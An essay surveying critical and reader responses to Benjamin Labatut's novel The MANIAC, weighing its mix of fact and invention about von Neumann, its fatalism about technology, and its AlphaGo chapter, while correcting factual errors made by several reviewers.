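Sharing the credit also spreads the blame, and Ben Cosman worried about the effect on readers. In *True Enough*, published in Cleveland Review of Books, he reads von Neumann's story as true crime, with the narrators as witnesses, and compares it with Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, which also takes the form of a hearing. The testimony against von Neumann is damning, but the witnesses mention so many other people who helped that a reader starts to think someone else would have done what he did anyway.

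Cosman thinks the storytelling encourages this. As a boy, von Neumann takes apart an automatic loom, and his brother feels he has glimpsed the future. Feynman watches a bomb test and senses "a strange inevitability". Hardly anyone in the book faces a decision that could have gone the other way.

He heard the same thing from people who build AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said just before releasing a new model that other developers would not put on the same safety limits. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. Cosman argues that this belief is convenient for anyone who holds it, because building the technology first looks responsible if worse people are about to build it. Another critic excerpted on Book Marks worried that talk of AI replacing humanity can help companies avoid rules on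 bias and copyright today, but thought it churlish to hold this against a novel.

Adam Fales's reply to Cosman in Full Stop starts from the chapter "A god-shaped hole". In it, Szegő, a religious man who thinks mathematics is the closest people can come to the mind of God, watches von Neumann gaze happily at a parade of German tanks. Fales hears irony in the chapter's title. The witnesses can only approximate von Neumann, and the man they describe dies in agony, "just like any other man". Fales faults the insistence that technological forces are inevitable, and calls people's lack of control over them "one more man-made fiction". He reads the book as being about people who come to believe such a fiction.

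This is partly persuasive, and other reviewers found support for it. Garrett Biggs, in Chicago Review of Books, wrote that it is the characters who make gods "where others see an electrical socket". The reviewer for the socialist newspaper Morning Star even read the book as an argument against fatalism, concerned with what our tools ought to do as well as what they can do. The Dispatches reviewer saw an example to follow in Dán's refusal to play by her husband's rules.

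But Fales is wrong that the book has no omniscient perspective. Labatut introduces von Neumann in italic fragments, spread over a dozen pages, that no witness speaks. These fragments contain the book's boldest claims, including "smartest human being" and "an alien among us", and Cosman called them omniscient. The witnesses also clash less than Fales suggests. They disagree about whether von Neumann was kind, sane or safe to have around, but hardly ever about how powerful his mind was, so the irony mostly affects his character rather than his superhuman reputation.

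Von Neumann himself was less fatalistic than the debate suggests. Cosman, The Millions and The Stinging Fly all quote the line "For progress there is no cure" from "Can We Survive Technology?". None of them mentions his next point, that safety could only be relative and would depend on intelligent day-to-day judgment. He ended by saying that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. He assumed that people's choices would matter, though he offered no plan for collective restraint.

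They did matter for some of the projects von Neumann had in mind. The United States never launched the first strike he had favored. He also expected governments to learn to use the climate as a weapon, and in 1977 countries began signing a treaty against doing so. The treaty shows that a technology he foresaw could meet organized resistance, and Cosman is right that Labatut's story has little room for such resistance. It doesn't prove that countries could agree to restrain AI, because a weapon that barely works is easier to give up.

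### Distortion as a defense

The Millions offered a broader defense that would excuse most of these departures from the record. Its reviewer was puzzled that critics still object to mixing biography with invention after W. G. Sebald, the German writer whose books blend history, memoir and fiction. Sebald said that a writer adulterates the truth hoping to reach a higher one. Labatut similarly told Physics Today that a writer has to "pervert and distort" the raw materials to reach a truth that belongs to fiction. On this view, the complaint that the characters are thin is misplaced, because Labatut is writing about the dark force that seems to drive people toward new technology, and office gossip about von Neumann would distract from that.

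Labatut does label the book "fiction based on fact", so he isn't deceiving anyone about its genre. Some of his inventions are also harmless. Protean points out that Labatut has von Neumann play Go with Feynman at Los Alamos, which seems never to have happened. The scene prepares readers for Lee Sedol, and nobody will misunderstand the history of computing because of it.

The defense works less well when an invention supplies a cause. If Gödel's theorem didn't start von Neumann's moral decline, the book's warning about reason loses one of its main examples. The dark force that The Millions admires has the same problem. Whether anything drives technology forward regardless of what people decide is a question about history, and a novelist can't settle it with invented testimony. One critic excerpted on Book Marks called the book gripping but said its science and biography "lend a veneer of factual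 validity" to a fantasy, and advised reading it with "utmost skepticism".

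## How scientists, science writers and people who work with AI responded

Scientists and science writers are better placed than most readers to apply that skepticism, but few of them wrote about *The MANIAC*. The public record consists of one long review by a professor of computational science, several short pieces by science journalists and science-policy writers, an economist's blog post, and some informal reviews by people interested in AI. These responses are mostly warm, but people who give up on a book rarely review it, so they are weak evidence of what scientists in general think. They are better evidence of how technically informed people read the book, and of which fictional details those readers failed to recognize as invented.

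### Dan Rockmore and the "professor's loupe"

Dan Rockmore of Dartmouth College wrote the fullest response by a scientist, published in The New York Review of Books in April 2025. He called Labatut's *When We Cease to Understand the World* "science storytelling" rather than science writing, a description that Dartmouth's Neukom Institute later quoted. He compared the book with E. T. Bell's *Men of Mathematics* (1937), a set of short biographies that he found closer to the lives of the saints than to a textbook. Steingart objected to this kind of romanticizing, but Rockmore pointed out that Bell's book inspired generations of mathematicians.

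Rockmore admired much of *The MANIAC* too, and called one scene virtuosic. In it, Eugene Wigner finds the dying von Neumann drunk and sobbing as he struggles to put on tefillin, the leather straps that observant Jews wear for prayer. But Rockmore knew Wigner's memoir, which has none of this poetry. He began to doubt the other testimonies, and was distracted by trying to work out who had really said what. He contrasted the book with Louisa Hall's novel *Trinity* (2018), which describes Robert Oppenheimer through invented witnesses. Unlike Hall's witnesses, Labatut's have memoirs that can contradict them, and Rockmore thought that speaking through the dead in this way raises serious questions about a writer's responsibility.

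Telling fact from invention in the novel is hard even for a careful reader. Rockmore quotes von Neumann's remark that it would be "unethical" for scientists not to do what they know is feasible, and says that Labatut is ventriloquizing. But Klára Dán had already recorded these words in her unfinished memoir.

Rockmore concludes that the prose is "magnificent and engrossing if the professor's loupe can be set aside." One online bookseller's blurb for The MANIAC quotes the first three words but omits the condition, which is Rockmore's main reservation, and wrongly credits the quote to The New York Times Book Review. The blurb also includes "dizzying, unnerving, and packed with ideas" and "original and startling", phrases Rockmore wrote about Labatut's earlier book.

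Rockmore made some mistakes of his own about Go. He gives the number of possible chessboards as 10^120 and the number of possible Go boards as 10^170, and concludes that Go is fifty orders of magnitude more complicated. Only the Go figure counts boards. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172, and roughly one in a hundred of these is legal.

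But 10^120 is an estimate of possible chess *games*, which the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1950. Shannon allowed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and assumed 40 pairs in a typical game, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120. The number of legal chess positions is only about 10^44 or 10^45. Go has about 125 orders of magnitude more positions than chess, and over 200 orders of magnitude more possible games. Rockmore's mistake understates his own case that brute force can't master Go.

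He also writes that AlphaGo learned from "billions and billions of games", but the training DeepMind described in 2016 used tens of millions. His account of Move 78 is more misleading. He says AlphaGo's opponent won with a move that had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning, but that figure was the chance that a human would play it. The error makes a rare move seem miraculous, as Labatut's story already tends to do.

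Rockmore liked the AlphaGo chapter least. He noted that the pace slows, that quotations come from a documentary and that board positions take up a lot of space. At times, he wrote, the chapter "could have come from ChatGPT". He meant that the writing had gone flat, not that Labatut had used a chatbot. He thought Labatut's best writing was the strongest argument for a human ability that no one can mechanize.

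That argument is in tension with Rockmore's earlier observation that people keep moving the goalposts of what it means to be human as machines accomplish more. He warns that "we run the risk of being marched off the field." Choosing fine prose as the thing machines can't do looks like another such move. Rockmore seems to partly accept this, since he goes on to ask who knows what is ahead.

He ends with the cover, where a dark mushroom cloud looks like a photograph but came from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. This is an odd choice for a book that ends with a machine beating a man at what he considered an art. But publishers usually have the last word on covers, so it is weak evidence of Labatut's own attitude to AI.

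### Science writers and the borrowed bomb

Nautilus' *The Creeping Techno-Horror of “The MANIAC”* (2023) came out the day after the book. Its reviewer begins with a line in which Labatut's Feynman talks about the first atomic bombs as if they "had a will of their own". The reviewer looked for evidence that Feynman had said this, found none, and decided it didn't matter because the implications were more important.

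The same reviewer explains unusually clearly how the AlphaGo chapter frightens people. Without killer robots or a machine gone mad with power, the chapter shows a computer winning a board game. The reviewer calls this an "almost anecdotal occurrence" that becomes ominous because Labatut has linked it to nuclear weapons. The reviewer presents the link as a strength, and it is certainly effective, but putting two events side by side doesn't show that they are alike. The best reason to connect them is the remark about feasibility that Klára Dán recorded: scientists who feel obliged to build whatever they can may do so again. That reason concerns how people act and doesn't depend on AlphaGo winning.

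Nautilus also mistakenly makes the link seem closer by saying that Los Alamos built the MANIAC during the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that made the first atomic bombs. The computer began running seven years after those bombs fell.

In a Scientific American review excerpted by booksellers, Alan Scherstuhl says the book qualifies as science fiction of the kind Mary Shelley wrote, even though its science never goes beyond what has been reported in the real world. He thinks the warning in *Frankenstein*, that a breakthrough can break us, drives the whole book. Victor Frankenstein is an awkward match for the AlphaGo team, though, because he is horrified by his creature as soon as it moves.

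Josh Trapani's 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology, a science-policy magazine, is more thoughtful about von Neumann. Trapani notices that Labatut never lets von Neumann speak, "almost as if his brain were as impenetrable as a computer". He also leaves open whether von Neumann gave up looking for perfect order after Gödel or came to hope that machine intelligence would find the order that human minds could not. Most critics treated that question as settled. On the second reading, von Neumann's late interest in thinking machines continues his early work on axioms, and the novel's story of broken faith becomes less important.

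In a brief comment of his own, Trapani writes that it is "safe to say" that AI has so far amplified chaos rather than quelled it, but he gives no example.

Trapani's review, published in a policy magazine, also presents one of Labatut's inventions as fact. He takes his title from the line about the spider's web, which The Millions had identified as Labatut's own, and says von Neumann wrote it in "Can We Survive Technology?". Trapani uses the line to ask his central question, which is who we are if technology is part of us. He does quote the real ending of von Neumann's essay, which several literary critics left out.

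He makes a smaller mistake about the machines, writing that AlphaZero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. That was the score for AlphaGo Zero, a program that came between the two, which learned Go without any human games and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee.

Mathieu Denis, who heads the Centre for Science Futures at the International Science Council, expressed almost none of the dread that other reviewers felt. He warmly recommended the book, calling it "equally thriller, philosophical essay, and history book". He enjoyed the Go proverbs in the last part, such as "Don't make empty triangles", and the Los Alamos chess program that played without bishops. He felt he understood the pioneers of AI better after reading it, and thought this understanding would help people shape AI to improve science.

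Denis trusted the book too much as history. He repeats its claim that von Neumann stopped working on theoretical mathematics after Gödel's discovery, but von Neumann went on to work on algebras in the 1930s. The book is also a thin history of AI. It skips from von Neumann's death in 1957 to Garry Kasparov's defeat in 1997 and then to DeepMind, missing most of the development of the neural networks that AlphaGo depends on.

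Alex Tabarrok, who appears to have written a post about The MANIAC on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, enjoyed the book and said that many of its stories would be familiar to the blog's readers. A catalog copy of the post names him in its rights line, and the phrase "As Tyler noted" suggests that the blog's other regular author, Tyler Cowen, did not write it.

He identifies "fear and awe in the presence of great intelligence" as a running theme. Wigner confesses to an inferiority complex that winning a Nobel Prize didn't cure, and the mathematician George Pólya is afraid of von Neumann after watching him solve a problem in minutes. Kasparov and Lee later feel something similar when they play against machines. This theme is a better reason than the bomb for joining the two halves of the book, since von Neumann's friends had spent decades around someone more intelligent than they were.

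Wigner and Pólya's experience of von Neumann was less frightening than the novel suggests. Wigner won his Nobel Prize, Pólya had a long and famous career, and both gained from talking to him. The comparison between von Neumann and AI is also limited in an important way, because he was one man who needed sleep and colleagues, while a company can run as many copies of a program as its computers allow. Tabarrok asks what the book's link between rationality and insanity means for AI but doesn't answer the question.

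### Readers close to AI

It is hard to find any public comment on the book by Demis Hassabis, who is one of its characters, or by any other leading AI researcher, though they are the people best qualified to judge the AlphaGo chapter. The same is true of George Dyson, who wrote a history of the Princeton computer, and Ananyo Bhattacharya, who wrote a recent biography of von Neumann. Their silence is not evidence that they disliked the book, but none of AlphaGo's makers seems to have publicly confirmed or corrected Labatut's account of what they were thinking.

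AlphaGo's developers have talked a lot about the match, and their mood is very different from Labatut's. In the accounts that *AI Finds A Way* collects, Move 37 made a "beautiful pattern in the middle of the board". One researcher remembers spending the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. The developers were puzzled and delighted, but their program was also winning.

Amateur readers with an interest in AI have said more about the book. One of them reviewed it on a web forum where many people discuss AI risk, and called it a favorite read of the 2020s. The reviewer is not an expert and usually prefers business books and adventure stories. They recommended stopping before the AlphaGo part and watching the 2017 documentary, which they found more detailed and more moving. They also called the book historically accurate, explaining in the comments that they had looked up the parts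 that seemed doubtful and found them generally sound. That check would miss inventions that seemed plausible, such as the spider's web.

Another commenter complained that the review itself sounded like a language model's work, or perhaps was just hackneyed. The reviewer had used Google's Gemini to correct the grammar but not to write whole sentences. Like Rockmore, the commenter used "AI" to mean lifeless prose.

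Tom Johnson (2026), in *Review of The MANIAC, by Benjamin Labatut*, connected most with the part that the forum reviewer would skip. Johnson is a technical writer on Google Maps, so he works for the company that owns DeepMind, though he writes on his blog in his own name. He thinks the last part could be called "the death of play". In his reading, Lee loves Go because two players make something beautiful together, and a machine he can't beat takes that away. Johnson sees a dark irony in von Neumann's deathbed remark that a thinking machine would have to play like a child, because the machines learn to play just as Lee loses the desire to.

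Johnson felt some of this himself. He had been writing less on his blog for a couple of years, perhaps because of AI, and he wondered what the point was when a program could interpret a 300-page book in seconds. Yet he was glad to hand over the drudgery of writing software documentation. He also had doubts about his reading list. He had once run a book club on cars, and after two and a half years nearly every book had been against them. Now the same thing was happening with AI. Thoughtful books about a technology are often critical of it, so someone who learns about AI mainly from such books will get a darker picture than someone who mainly uses it.

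His reading makes Lee's loss of interest look quicker than it was, since Lee kept playing professionally for more than three years after the match. Lee was discouraged, but one champion's reaction isn't enough to judge what happened to the game. Other players kept playing and, according to *Learning to Play*, now look to AlphaGo's games for ideas.

Johnson also concludes from AlphaGo Zero that to reach the highest levels of logic, "you must strip away humanity entirely." He connects this with Ehrenfest's killing of his disabled son, as though people were a burden that the engineers had to remove. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives a less bleak account in *AI Finds A Way*. During training, AlphaGo Zero began to play joseki, the standard opening patterns that humans use, and later dropped some of them for patterns of its own that people hadn't known. Because the program had never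 seen a human game, its discovery of joseki suggests that centuries of players had got a good deal right.

### Move 78 and the brick wall

About half a dozen people discussed the novel with Johnson on August 16, 2026, in I'd Rather Be Writing's *AI Book Club recording of The MANIAC by Benjamin Labatut*. One of them, Nathan, was so puzzled by the Ehrenfest chapter that he asked the chatbot Claude why the book included it. Another, Lois, hadn't finished the book because she found it jarring to read invented versions of events she knew about.

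Nathan called Move 78 the "one saving grace" of the match. He thought the crowd cheered because it was looking for a spark of individuality that people believe they all have. Johnson had just called Lee's win a fluke, almost a glitch. He wondered whether everyone should now be making their own Move 78, but admitted he didn't know what that would mean. An AI-generated summary on the same page makes a much stronger claim, that the moment "reads as proof" that human creativity can still surprise the machine.

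During the game, Hassabis explained on Twitter that AlphaGo went wrong on move 79, its reply to Lee, but that its estimated chance of winning stayed at around 70 percent until it collapsed around move 87. Lee had led it into a position that it evaluated badly, which neither "glitch" nor "proof" describes very well. The strange moves that followed, which Trapani compares to hallucination, are more simply explained by AlphaGo's objective, which was to win by any margin, however small. Once it was behind, keeping the score close had no value, so it tended to play moves that would work only if its opponent made a mistake.

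The ring trick that beat KataGo also supports Nathan's idea that unexpected play can defeat a very strong program. But another program discovered the trick and people learned it afterward, so programs can produce unexpected play too.

The group had better answers than Move 78 to the idea that unbeatable machines mean the death of play. One member said that nobody would play tug of war with a brick wall, so an unbeatable machine is a bad opponent, and people can play with other people instead. Lois, who used to play competitive Scrabble, said that tournament money had dried up, possibly because of computers, but a core of players carried on. They still study the games of Nigel Richards, the best human player, though a top program could probably beat him. Johnson plays basketball for fun, though he knows he could never beat even a college player.

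These examples fit games and hobbies better than work. A Scrabble player can ignore the computer, but a technical writer whose employer can get documentation from a program may not have that choice. Nathan made a similar distinction, saying that AI made sense when he was writing for an organization and that he could still write for pleasure on his own time.

In his reading notes, Boris Smus questions whether the machines in the book play at all. He says AlphaZero took a narrow path to mastery and still lacks the open-ended immersion that children show when they learn. This is a good objection to Labatut's ending, which presents AlphaZero as the answer to von Neumann's deathbed remark. AlphaZero's training added random noise to its choices so that it would try moves it rated poorly, but what it learned from them depended on whether it won or lost. It could not change the game halfway through,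 the way a child playing with blocks can.
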